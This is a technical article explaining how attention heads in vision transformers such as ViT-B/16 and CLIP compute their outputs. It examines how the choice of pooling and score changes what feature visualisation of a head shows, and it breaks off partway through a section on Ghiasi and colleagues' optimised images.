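# Visualising attention heads in vision transformers and the effect of pooling choices

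## What an attention head computes

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its attention heads carry information from one patch to another, and even a small ViT can contain more than a hundred of them. Each head's function emerges in training and isn't assigned by a person, so interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have to find out afterwards what each one does. A common approach is to visualise a head with an artificial image or a set of photographs that activate it strongly, or with an overlay that marks the patches with the largest attention weights.

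For a single image, an attention head produces tens of thousands of numbers. Finding the image that activates the head most strongly requires first reducing these numbers to one. Any such reduction is called pooling, whether it takes a mean, a sum, a maximum or a vector's length, or selects one entry and discards the rest.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applies the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The smallest of its three main models, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and represents each image patch by 768 numbers. It is called ViT-B/16 when the patches are 16 × 16 pixels.

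An image at the training resolution of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (The two figures match by coincidence at this model size; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024.) The model then adds a learned position vector to each token. Without it, the later layers could not distinguish the top left corner from the centre. The position vectors do not initially encode which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of the grid from data.

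The sequence also includes a CLS ("classification") token, which brings the total to 197 tokens. This token corresponds to no patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It collects information from the patches as it passes through the network, and its final state is used as a summary of the whole image.

Each of the 12 layers has two steps. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token separately. Neither step replaces what was there before; each adds its result to it. Writing $Z$ for the table of 197 token vectors, one layer computes

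$$Z' = Z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{LN}(Z')),$$

where LN stands for layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token the residual stream. They worked with small language models, but the algebra carries over to images. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. They also point out that a token's stream often holds information about other tokens, which matters a good deal for pictures of attention: after a few layers, the token at the position of a dog's ear may carry facts about the rest of the dog, or about the background. A head that attends to that position is not necessarily responding to the pixels there.

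Training determines what the CLS token has to summarise. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models to name the category of an image. Much of the work on attention heads instead uses CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a linear projection into a shared vector space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model computes the similarity between every image and every caption, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared about a billion combinations. The trained model can score any image against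 any phrase, so it can classify images without specific training for the task by choosing the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. ViT-B/16 is one of three ViTs that Radford and colleagues used as image encoders. Apart from an added normalisation before the first layer and a different initialisation, they kept closely to the original design, so the same formulas describe a head in CLIP.

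### Queries, keys and values

ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each attention layer, 144 in total. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, since 768 divided among 12 heads leaves 64 apiece. It owns four weight matrices. The first three turn the normalised vector $x_i$ of token $i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V .$$

The query, key and value of token $i$ are linear maps of the same vector. The head compares the query with other tokens' keys to determine how much token $i$ attends to each of them, and compares the key with their queries to determine how much they attend to token $i$. The value is what token $i$ passes on when another token attends to it.

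The head then compares every query with every key. The attention logit for the pair $(i, j)$ is the scaled dot product

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} .$$

The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Without it, dot products had done worse than a rival formula when the vectors were long. A softmax turns the logits of each query into positive weights that sum to 1:

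$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(\ell_{im})} .$$

The full table $A$ is the attention pattern. Row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention among all 197 tokens, itself included. If a query had only three keys, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits in a row. A large logit therefore does not guarantee a large weight. The table of logits can also look quite different from the table of weights. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, found the logits sometimes easier to read than the weights, and listed the relation between the two as an open question.

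With the pattern in hand, the head takes a weighted sum of the values for each token and passes it through its fourth matrix, the output weights $W_O$, which stretch 64 numbers back to 768:

$$r_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = r_i W_O .$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head output at token $i$, the quantity that the head adds to the residual stream there.

Most of this theory was developed for language models, which usually let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a ViT, as Joseph stresses, attention runs in both directions, and every patch can attend to every other. The table of attention weights is still not symmetric, because the weight from the ear to the tail and the weight from the tail to the ear come from different queries and keys. A head may have one large and the other close to zero.

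### A layer as a sum of heads

Textbook descriptions of attention obscure the role of the single head. In the usual account, the layer joins the 12 vectors $r_i$ end to end into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed that cutting this matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, gives the same result as a sum:

$$[\,r_i^{1},\; r_i^{2},\; \dots,\; r_i^{12}\,]\, W_O^{\text{layer}} \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{12} r_i^{h}\, W_O^{h} .$$

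The heads in an attention layer run independently, and each adds its own term to the layer's output, so we can describe what a single head contributes.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) breaks the sum down further, writing the attention output at the CLS token as a sum over both heads and tokens. Each term is what one head added from one position, such as the patch in row 3, column 7. The terms cover only direct contributions. Whatever a head adds in an early layer also changes the input of every later layer, and its own term does not include those effects.

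### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four weight matrices of a head always act in pairs. Substituting the definitions into the formulas above gives

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, (W_Q W_K^{\top})\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; x_j\, (W_V W_O) .$$

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the QK part of the head and determines where it attends. $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ is the OV part (VO in some papers) and determines what the head writes once it attends. Both are 768 × 768 matrices, but each passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck and therefore has rank at most 64, so the head can read only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

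Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of source tokens is separable from what it reads from them and how it writes the result. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an apple. The attention pattern routes information from the apple patch to the CLS token, while the OV part determines which property is passed on, such as redness. Another head could have the same attention pattern on the same photograph but pass on roundness, and an overlay of attention weights would look identical for both heads.

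The separation is exact once the attention pattern is fixed, but both parts read the same token vectors, so changing the image changes both the pattern and the values. Gentile and colleagues also caution that how much a head actually writes in a given direction depends on the tokens it receives and the attention they get. The OV matrix on its own describes what a head can write, which may be more than it writes on any ordinary photograph. Layer normalisation slightly complicates the algebra, so the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* folds the normalisation's learned scale and shift into the head's own matrices.

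### How much one head produces

For one image, a head in ViT-B/16 computes a 197 × 197 table of attention weights, or 38,809 numbers. It also computes 197 weighted sums of values with 64 numbers each, or 12,608 in all. The output weights then project these sums into the wider residual stream.

A feed-forward neuron is far simpler than an attention head. The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 positions is one neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, then applies the nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation at that token.

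| Unit in ViT-B/16 | What it yields for one image | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron | one activation per token | 197 |
| Attention head, pattern | 197 × 197 weights | 38,809 |
| Attention head, weighted sums of values | 197 vectors of 64 numbers | 12,608 |
| Attention head, output after $W_O$ | 197 vectors of 768 numbers | 151,296 |

The last two rows hold the same information in different coordinates, provided the output weights lose none of the 64 dimensions. A head differs from a neuron in more than size. A neuron's activations at different tokens all measure the same thing, so a user can take the largest or the average and still know what the figure refers to, whereas the numbers from a head measure several things at once. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads in language models, also starts from the problem that heads are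 harder to visualise than neurons.

The raw pattern is awkward to display. Joseph's interactive viewer used a model with 50 tokens, which gives a 50 × 50 table, because patterns from models with 16-pixel patches were too large for it to draw comfortably. In the last layer of a 197-token model, the output depends only on the CLS token, so 196 of the 197 rows in each head's pattern don't affect it.

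Researchers sometimes summarise a head with a single number. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed each head's average attention distance, which is how far across the image the head attends, weighted by its attention pattern and averaged over many images. Even in the lowest layers, some heads attended across most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches. This distance describes a head's reach but doesn't show what kind of image content the head responds to.

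### Feature visualisation

Researchers borrowed feature visualisation from work on convolutional networks, the standard image models before ViTs. The technique shows what a unit responds to by presenting inputs that push up a score for that unit. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map with one number per position that records how strongly the filter responds there. The filter applies the same weights everywhere, so the sum or average over the map rises when more of the image contains whatever the filter detects. This makes it a natural score for the channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article that did much to popularise the method, credits the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The article describes maximising a single neuron at one position, a whole channel or a whole layer, and uses the channel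 for most of its images.

The technique takes two forms. In activation maximisation, a program starts from random noise, computes how the target score $s(x)$ would change with each pixel of the image $x$, and nudges the pixels accordingly:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x s(x),$$

with a small step size $\eta$, over and over until the score is high. Left to itself this procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise, so practical versions add constraints that favour more natural images. The other form needs no gradients. It runs a large collection of real photographs through the network, ranks them by the same score, and shows the winners, the top-activating images.

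Real photographs and optimised images each make up for a weakness of the other. In real photographs, a unit that responds to one thing may seem to respond to whatever usually appears beside it, and an optimised image can separate the two. But optimisation tends to show a single extreme case. In one example from the Distill article, an optimised image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Several optimised images, made to differ from one another, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Another neuron in the article responds to cats, foxes and cars, which no single image would show.

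In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied feature visualisation to ViTs after overcoming several obstacles. They found the familiar progression from abstract patterns in early layers to concrete objects in late ones. They also found that some neurons in CLIP-trained models respond to semantic concepts rather than visual features.

Both forms need the score $s(x)$, and an attention head does not define one. A researcher might use the largest weight in the pattern, the average logit over all pairs of tokens, the length of the head output at the CLS token, or the match between that output and some chosen direction. The mean of the whole pattern would not work, because each row sums to 1 and the mean is therefore 1/197 for every image. An optimiser can increase any of the other scores, and a search can rank images by them, but they measure different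 parts of what the head computes. Which score should represent a head, and how much does the picture depend on that choice?

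## How pooling turns a head into a single score

Scoring an attention head requires choosing what to measure and how to pool the measurements. For a query at token $i$ and a key at token $j$, a researcher can measure the attention weight $A_{ij}$ or the logit $\ell_{ij}$. They can also measure one of the 768 coordinates of the head output $h_i$, its norm $\lVert h_i \rVert$, or its projection $h_i \cdot u$ on a direction $u$ chosen beforehand, such as the direction that CLIP assigns to a phrase.

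We can work out much of what each score rewards using algebra, before running an optimiser. Derivations without a named source come from the definitions of attention, not from published work, and the worked examples use made-up numbers. $N$ is the number of tokens, which is 197 in ViT-B/16.

### Attention weights

Each row sums to 1, so the mean of a single row or of the whole attention pattern is always $1/N$. This score is constant, so its gradient is zero. Activation maximisation can therefore only follow rounding errors, and a ranking of photographs by this score would be arbitrary.

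Leaving out the CLS token makes the average vary, but not in a useful way. The mean weight from query $i$ to the 196 patches is $(1 - A_{i,\text{CLS}})/196$, so it rises only when the query attends less to the CLS token and does not depend on how attention is distributed among the patches.

A single weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the image content, but its gradient with respect to its own logit is $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$. This is 0.25 when the weight is one half but only about 0.005 when attention is uniform over 197 tokens, so an optimiser starting from noise may make slow progress. The logarithm of the weight has a gradient of $1 - A_{ij}$, which is close to 1 at the start, and the same image maximises both scores. Both scores tie the visualisation to two fixed positions, and both can rise when the logits of the other keys fall, even if the pair's own logit stays the same.

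Taking the largest weight in the table removes the dependence on fixed positions. However, if one token receives nearly all the attention in every image, the maximum stays near 1 and doesn't distinguish between images. Another option is the sum of squared weights in a row, which measures how concentrated the attention is. The rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both score 0.66, against 0.33 for a uniform row, so this score is higher when attention is concentrated, regardless of which token receives it.

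### Logits and the key shift

Logits have no fixed sum, so their mean can change. It factorises into an average query and an average key:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{\bar q\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \bar q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i,\quad \bar k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j k_j .$$

The score does not show which query matches which key. For example, with two tokens and no scaling, if the queries are (4, 0) and (0, 4) and the keys are the same two vectors, the logits are 16 for each token with itself and 0 otherwise, so each token attends almost entirely to itself. If all four vectors are (2, 2), every logit is 8 and attention is uniform. The mean logit is 8 in both cases.

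A high mean logit may also reflect something that softmax discards. Adding the same vector $c$ to every key gives

$$\ell_{ij} \;\rightarrow\; \ell_{ij} + \frac{q_i\cdot c}{\sqrt{64}} .$$

Adding the same vector $c$ to every key shifts all the logits in a query's row by the same amount, so the attention weights don't change. For example, if a row of logits goes from (2, 1, 0) to (12, 11, 10), its mean rises from 1 to 11 but the weights stay the same. Adding $c$ to every query instead can change the weights, because the extra term $c \cdot k_j$ varies from key to key.

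Many transformers add a learned bias vector to all keys. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved that this bias is redundant. They also replaced the biases in trained language models with random numbers between −5 and 5. In a RoBERTa-large model that classified sentences by sentiment, random key biases left accuracy at 96.44%. Random query biases lowered it to 70.07%, and random value biases to 49.08%.

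This redundancy is a serious problem for the mean logit as a score. Changing the key bias by $c$ changes the mean logit by $\bar q \cdot c/\sqrt{64}$, and $\bar q$ differs between images. Two copies of a ViT that differ only in their key biases would therefore compute the same outputs for every photograph, yet their mean logits could rank the photographs differently. An optimiser that changes only pixels might have a similar effect by adding a feature to every patch, such as an overall tint, that moves all the keys in one direction. If the queries stayed the same, the score would rise and the attention pattern would not change.

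The argument also applies to a score that Ghiasi and colleagues used. They maximised one coordinate summed over all patches, for queries, keys and values as well as feed-forward neurons. For a key, this sum depends only on the average of the patch keys, but the way a query divides its attention among the patches depends only on how their keys differ from that average. The score therefore measures the part of the keys that can affect only how attention is split between the patches as a group and the CLS token. This may be one reason their optimised images for keys were hard to interpret, although it would not explain the similar trouble with queries and values.

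Subtracting the mean of each row solves the problem of the key shift. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, calls the result the energy field:

$$E_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \ell_{im} = \log A_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \log A_{im} .$$

Lee introduced the centred logit for language models, partly because a query with a large norm can have high logits with all keys, including irrelevant ones. The centred logit measures how far a query's logit for one key is from its mean over all keys, and centring doesn't change the attention weights after softmax. Because the mean of the centred logits over a row is always zero, they must be read at selected query-key pairs or pooled in another way. For example, the variance of $E_{ij}$ within a row measures how selective a query is.

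### Adding up outputs over tokens

Scores built from the head output also include what the head writes. The simplest pooled version is the mean output over all tokens, which can be rearranged:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_jW_O = \sum_j a_j\,v_jW_O, \qquad a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{ij} .$$

Here $a_j$ is the average attention that token $j$ receives, and these averages add up to 1. The mean output therefore gives the most weight to the values of the tokens that receive the most attention. Suppose there are three tokens and every query's attention weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). If the attention pattern stays fixed, changing the third token's value moves the mean output eight times as far as making the same change to the first token's value.

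Mean pooling favours attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention from most queries regardless of what the image shows there. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found about two or three such tokens per image in large ViTs. A sink dominates the mean only if its value vector is not close to zero, but the gradient through the values is concentrated at the sink even when it is.

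Pooling the outputs before or after taking their norm gives different scores. If a head adds (3, 0) at one token and (−3, 0) at another, the mean output is (0, 0), with norm 0, while the mean of the two norms is 3. In general,

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i \Bigr\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert ,$$

with equality only when all nonzero outputs point the same way. The norm of the mean rewards images on which the head writes the same thing everywhere. The mean norm rewards large outputs of any kind, so it can keep track of a head that marks objects with one sign and their background with the other.

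The norm of a head's output does not depend on its direction, so an output of (3, 0) that signals redness gets the same score as an output of (0, 3) that signals roundness. If a head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions, ranking images by norm may mix images from all of them. In activation maximisation, the gradient of $\lVert h_i \rVert$ with respect to the output is $h_i/\lVert h_i\rVert$, the direction in which the output already points, so the starting noise can influence which function the final image shows.

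The norm of a head's output also includes any constant that the head adds for every image. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so, as Namazifar and colleagues showed, a bias added to every value passes through the weighted sum unchanged. Suppose this bias contributes (10, 0) to a head's output on every image. A photograph that adds (0, 3) gives a norm of 10.4, while one that adds only (1, 0) gives 11. The second photograph ranks higher, despite its weaker response, because that response points in the same direction as the constant.

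The share of this constant that belongs to the head is also arbitrary. The attention layer has its own output bias, and moving a constant from one head's value bias into that shared bias leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts value biases in multi-head attention as irrelevant. Subtracting the head's average output over a set of images before taking the norm removes the constant.

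Projection on a direction $u$ avoids these difficulties. The score at token $i$ is

$$s_i = h_i\cdot u = \sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad c_j = v_jW_O\cdot u ,$$

where $c_j$ is what token $j$ would contribute if it received all the attention. A constant in the output raises the projection by the same amount for every image, so it alters neither the ranking nor the gradient. Pooling is simpler too, because the mean of the projections equals the projection of the mean.

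An optimiser can increase $s_i$ through the values or through the attention pattern. With the values fixed, the gradient with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \ell_{im}} = A_{im}\,(c_m - s_i),$$

so gradient steps move attention towards tokens that contribute more than the current weighted average and away from those that contribute less. In this respect the score involves both the QK part and the OV part of the head.

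For CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues project a head's contribution at the CLS token into the space that images and captions share, then take its dot product with a phrase's vector $u$. The score is easy to interpret, but it depends on the phrase the researcher chose. If the phrase is "red", an optimiser will search for an image that raises the score even if the head barely varies in that direction. It therefore helps to check how much of the head's total variation lies along $u$ before treating the image as a description of the head. Maximising $h_i \cdot u$ also cannot show what drives the output along $-u$.

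### Texture or a single object

Once every token has a score $s_i$, the pooling rule determines how the gradient is shared among them. The mean gives each token the same gradient, $1/N$. The maximum gives a gradient of 1 to the highest-scoring token and 0 to the rest. Log-sum-exp lies between these extremes:

$$\text{LSE}(s) = \log\sum_i \exp(s_i), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{LSE}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)} .$$

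The gradient of log-sum-exp pooling with respect to the token scores is the softmax of those scores. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the mean gives each token a gradient of 0.33, the maximum gives them 1, 0 and 0, and log-sum-exp gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, studied a version with an adjustable temperature $t$:

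$$\text{LAE}_t(s) = t\,\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(s_i/t)\Bigr).$$

It approaches the maximum as $t$ falls to 0 and the mean as $t$ grows without limit. For the scores above, a temperature of 0.5 gives gradients of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 5 gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1, the factor $1/n$ lowers the result by $\log n$, so adding tokens doesn't by itself raise it. When all images have the same number of tokens, this offset doesn't affect their ranking.

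The choice can reverse a ranking. Compare a texture that scores 1 at all 196 patches with images in which a single patch scores highly and the rest score 0:

| Image | Mean | Maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, 1 at every patch | 1.00 | 1 | 6.28 |
| One patch at 5, the rest at 0 | 0.03 | 5 | 5.84 |
| One patch at 6, the rest at 0 | 0.03 | 6 | 6.39 |

The mean ranks the texture well above the local object, and the maximum ranks the object higher. Log-sum-exp ranks the texture above an object scoring 5 but not above one scoring 6. When all the scores are very small, it ranks images much as the mean does, and when they are far apart, it resembles the maximum. The temperature therefore has to suit the head's typical spread of scores.

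All else being equal, we should expect optimising the mean to fill the image with repeated texture, and optimising the maximum to build one strong local feature. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) proposes something similar for convolutional networks, where training with maximum pooling picks out an object's most distinctive parts, while average pooling covers the whole object and some of its surroundings. That hypothesis is about training a network's weights, though, which is a different problem from optimising an image for a fixed ViT.

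Two things weaken the prediction. Earlier attention layers have already moved information between patches, so a token's score can depend on pixels anywhere in the image, and a gradient at one token may still alter the whole picture. Lowe and colleagues also point out that the gradient of the maximum jumps when the largest value moves from one element to another. An optimiser could therefore switch between patches or settle on whichever one scored highest in the initial noise.

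### The CLS token or all tokens

A score taken from the output at the CLS token alone involves no pooling over queries. It depends on one row of the attention pattern, though it still sums over all 197 source tokens. A mean over every token gives the CLS output a weight of only 1/197, about 0.5%.

If a model uses only the final CLS token, the CLS score is the better choice in the last layer, because an all-token mean would consist almost entirely of outputs that the model discards. In earlier layers, a head may carry information from one patch to another for later layers to use, and a CLS score would not measure this.

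An experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues suggests that much of the processing takes place between patches. They ran a ViT-B/16 without its CLS token in the first 11 layers, then inserted the same CLS vector for every image before the twelfth. The model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. For that model, CLS scores would be a poor guide to most early heads. CLIP's CLS token may collect information earlier or later, and the experiment tested whole layers, so it cannot show where any individual head moves information.

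When applied to individual patch tokens after the last layer, without further training, the trained classifier averaged 75.75% accuracy across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. By that stage the patches hold much the same information as the CLS token, so the choice of token should matter less for scores computed from the final state. Individual heads within the last layer may still produce different outputs at different tokens.

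### Pooling over heads

Researchers often combine all the heads in a layer into one map. Suppose that two heads have the following rows for the same query over three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

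The mean row suggests a head that divides its attention between tokens 1 and 3, although neither head does this. Two heads that both had the row (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) would give the same mean. The maximum keeps both peaks, but its values no longer sum to 1. The minimum keeps only the attention that the heads have in common, which here is equal for all tokens. Rescaling it would therefore give each token a third, as if both heads attended equally to every token.

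Averaging the attention patterns also loses which head's values each pattern applies to. Suppose head A gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and token 3 a weight of 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose also that, before weighting, token 1 contributes 1 along some direction $u$ through head A, token 3 contributes 1 through head B, and everything else contributes 0. Together the heads write $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. If token 3 instead contributes through head A and token 1 through head B, they write $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The mean pattern gives each token a weight of 0.45, so applying it to both heads gives 0.9 in either case.

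The attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so pooling them by summing correctly describes the layer. The sum cannot describe any single head, because many different sets of head outputs can have the same sum.

### Why coordinates inside a head have no fixed meaning

The 64 numbers in a head's weighted sum of values may look like 64 separate features. They depend, however, on an arbitrary choice of axes. Let $R$ be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and change two of the head's weight matrices as follows:

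$$W_V' = W_VR, \qquad W_O' = R^{-1}W_O .$$

The weighted sum becomes $r_i' = r_iR$, while the head output is

$$h_i' = r_iR\,R^{-1}W_O = r_iW_O = h_i .$$

The attention pattern doesn't involve these matrices, so the head computes the same function as before. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma and concludes that the output of attention can determine only the product $W_VW_O$. The result is algebraically exact, but *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that rounding can introduce small differences when a computer stores the new weights.

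Suppose a head's weighted sum is (3, 0) for one image and (0, 4) for another, so the second image has the larger norm. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 changes the sums to (30, 0) and (0, 4), which gives the first image the larger norm. Exchanging the two coordinates would reverse the images' ranking by first coordinate. Neither change affects the model's behaviour if the output weights compensate for it.

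Queries and keys have a similar freedom, because multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse of its transpose leaves every logit unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. The norms of keys and the angles between them change in this way. Logits do not, but the redundant key bias can still shift them, so the centred logits are safer.

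Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. They accept this, but say that anyone drawing a broader conclusion from the geometry must show that it is stable across training runs. Training could well produce axes with some regularity, but the algebra shows only that the head's function doesn't require it.

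Some models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions and so allow fewer changes of basis. Yao and colleagues find that the norms and angles of keys still fail the test in these models. The freedom to change basis between values and output weights does not depend on the position encoding.

Summing a coordinate over patches gives a much better-justified score for a feed-forward neuron than for a query, key or value. The feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so arbitrarily mixing the neurons would change what the layer computes.

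A score that depends on arbitrary coordinates can affect practical decisions. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rewrote the query and key weights of a sentiment-classifying language model without changing its predictions, then used the size of the weight gradients to decide which heads to remove. The choices for the two versions differed in four of 22 heads, and one pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy while the other reached 50.92%. Activation maximisation uses gradients with respect to the image instead of the weights, and Kim notes that these stay the same when they come from a loss on the model's output. By the same reasoning, gradients of a score based on attention weights or on $h_i$ stay the same under these rewritings of the head, but gradients of a score based on one coordinate of $r_i$ can change.

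Changing the basis inside the head does not affect the 768 coordinates of $h_i$, but rotating the whole residual stream does. Kim describes compression methods that rotate a network's internal representation without changing its function. A rotation of the residual stream preserves the norm of $h_i$, and also its projection on a text direction if that direction rotates with the stream. Another way to avoid arbitrary axes is to use the singular vectors of $W_VW_O$, which depend only on the product.

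The scores compare as follows:

| Score | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention weight | Nothing | Equals $1/N$ for every image |
| One attention weight | Attention from one position to another | Fixes two positions; small gradient near 0 and 1 |
| Mean logit | Alignment of the average query and average key | Can rise through a key shift that leaves attention unchanged |
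| One coordinate of a query, key, value or $r_i$ | Movement along one internal axis | The axis can change while the head's function stays the same |
| One coordinate of $h_i$ | Output along one axis of the residual stream | Survives changes inside the head, but not a rotation of the stream |
| Norm of the mean output | Similar outputs across tokens | Opposite outputs cancel; sinks can dominate |
| Mean norm of the outputs | Large outputs in any direction | Mixes functions and includes constants unless centred |
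| Projection of $h_i$ on a chosen direction | Output along that direction | May show a direction that matters little to the head |
| Mean over tokens | A moderate response everywhere | Dilutes a strong local response |
| Maximum over tokens | One strong local response | Ignores all other tokens; abrupt gradient |
| Log-sum-exp over tokens | Strong responses, and many moderate ones | Depends on the scale of the scores and the temperature |
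| CLS output only | What the head adds to the image summary | Misses transfers between patches |
| Mean pattern over heads | Tokens that receive much attention across heads | May match no actual head; separates patterns from values |

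## Images optimised to excite a head

Work on activation maximisation in ViTs usually starts from Ghiasi et al. (2022), who obtained clear images from feed-forward neurons but mostly noise from queries, keys and values. Others have since tried to optimise images for heads directly in informal projects, with mixed results.

### Building the image step by step

Ghiasi and colleagues pick a layer $l$ and a feature $i$, meaning one coordinate of the vectors in that layer. The feature has a separate value $(f_{l,i})_p$ at each patch $p$, and the target score is the sum of these values:

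$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}(x, l, i) = \sum_p (f_{l,i})_p .$$

The program starts from random noise and repeats three steps 400 times:

1. Make eight copies of the current image and alter each copy at random.
2. Run the copies through the network, add up their target scores and subtract a penalty for roughness.
3. Compute how the result would change with each pixel of the original image, and adjust the pixels to raise it.

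Writing $a_k$ for the $k$-th random alteration, the procedure looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_k \Bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}(a_k(x), l, i) - \lambda\,\text{TV}(a_k(x))\Bigr].$$

TV is total variation, which in its simplest form adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Four pixels in a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages fine checkerboard noise. Its weight $\lambda$ is only 0.00005. The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward roughness in a maximisation.

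The random alterations make it harder for the optimiser to exploit accidents of a particular image:

- **Jitter** shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction. In ViT-B/16 that is two patch widths, so a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the patch grid gains little.
- **Colour shift** multiplies the pixel values by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random offset to each colour channel. A pattern that depends on one exact tint or contrast becomes less reliable.
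- **Added noise** changes every pixel independently. Its standard deviation falls from 0.5 at the start to 0 at the end, so the optimiser can settle fine details late in the run. Ghiasi and colleagues call this step Gaussian smoothing, although it doesn't blur the image.

The step size also shrinks to zero during the run. One image took at most 90 seconds on a 12 GB graphics card.

These settings suit a sum over patches, because a feature still counts when jitter moves it to a different patch. They work less well for a target with a fixed position, such as the attention logit from patch 10 to patch 30, because jitter keeps moving the relevant content away from both patches and may smear the resulting image. *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, Ottlik's undated slides about a small ViT, recommends fewer transformations for ViTs than for convolutional networks.

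### Clear neurons and noisy attention vectors

Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models, including several that depart from the original ViT design. They usually targeted feed-forward neurons just after the nonlinear function, where ViT-B/16 has 3,072 values per token. They paired each optimised image with the real photographs that most strongly activated the same neuron, and with a map of the neuron's activation at each patch.

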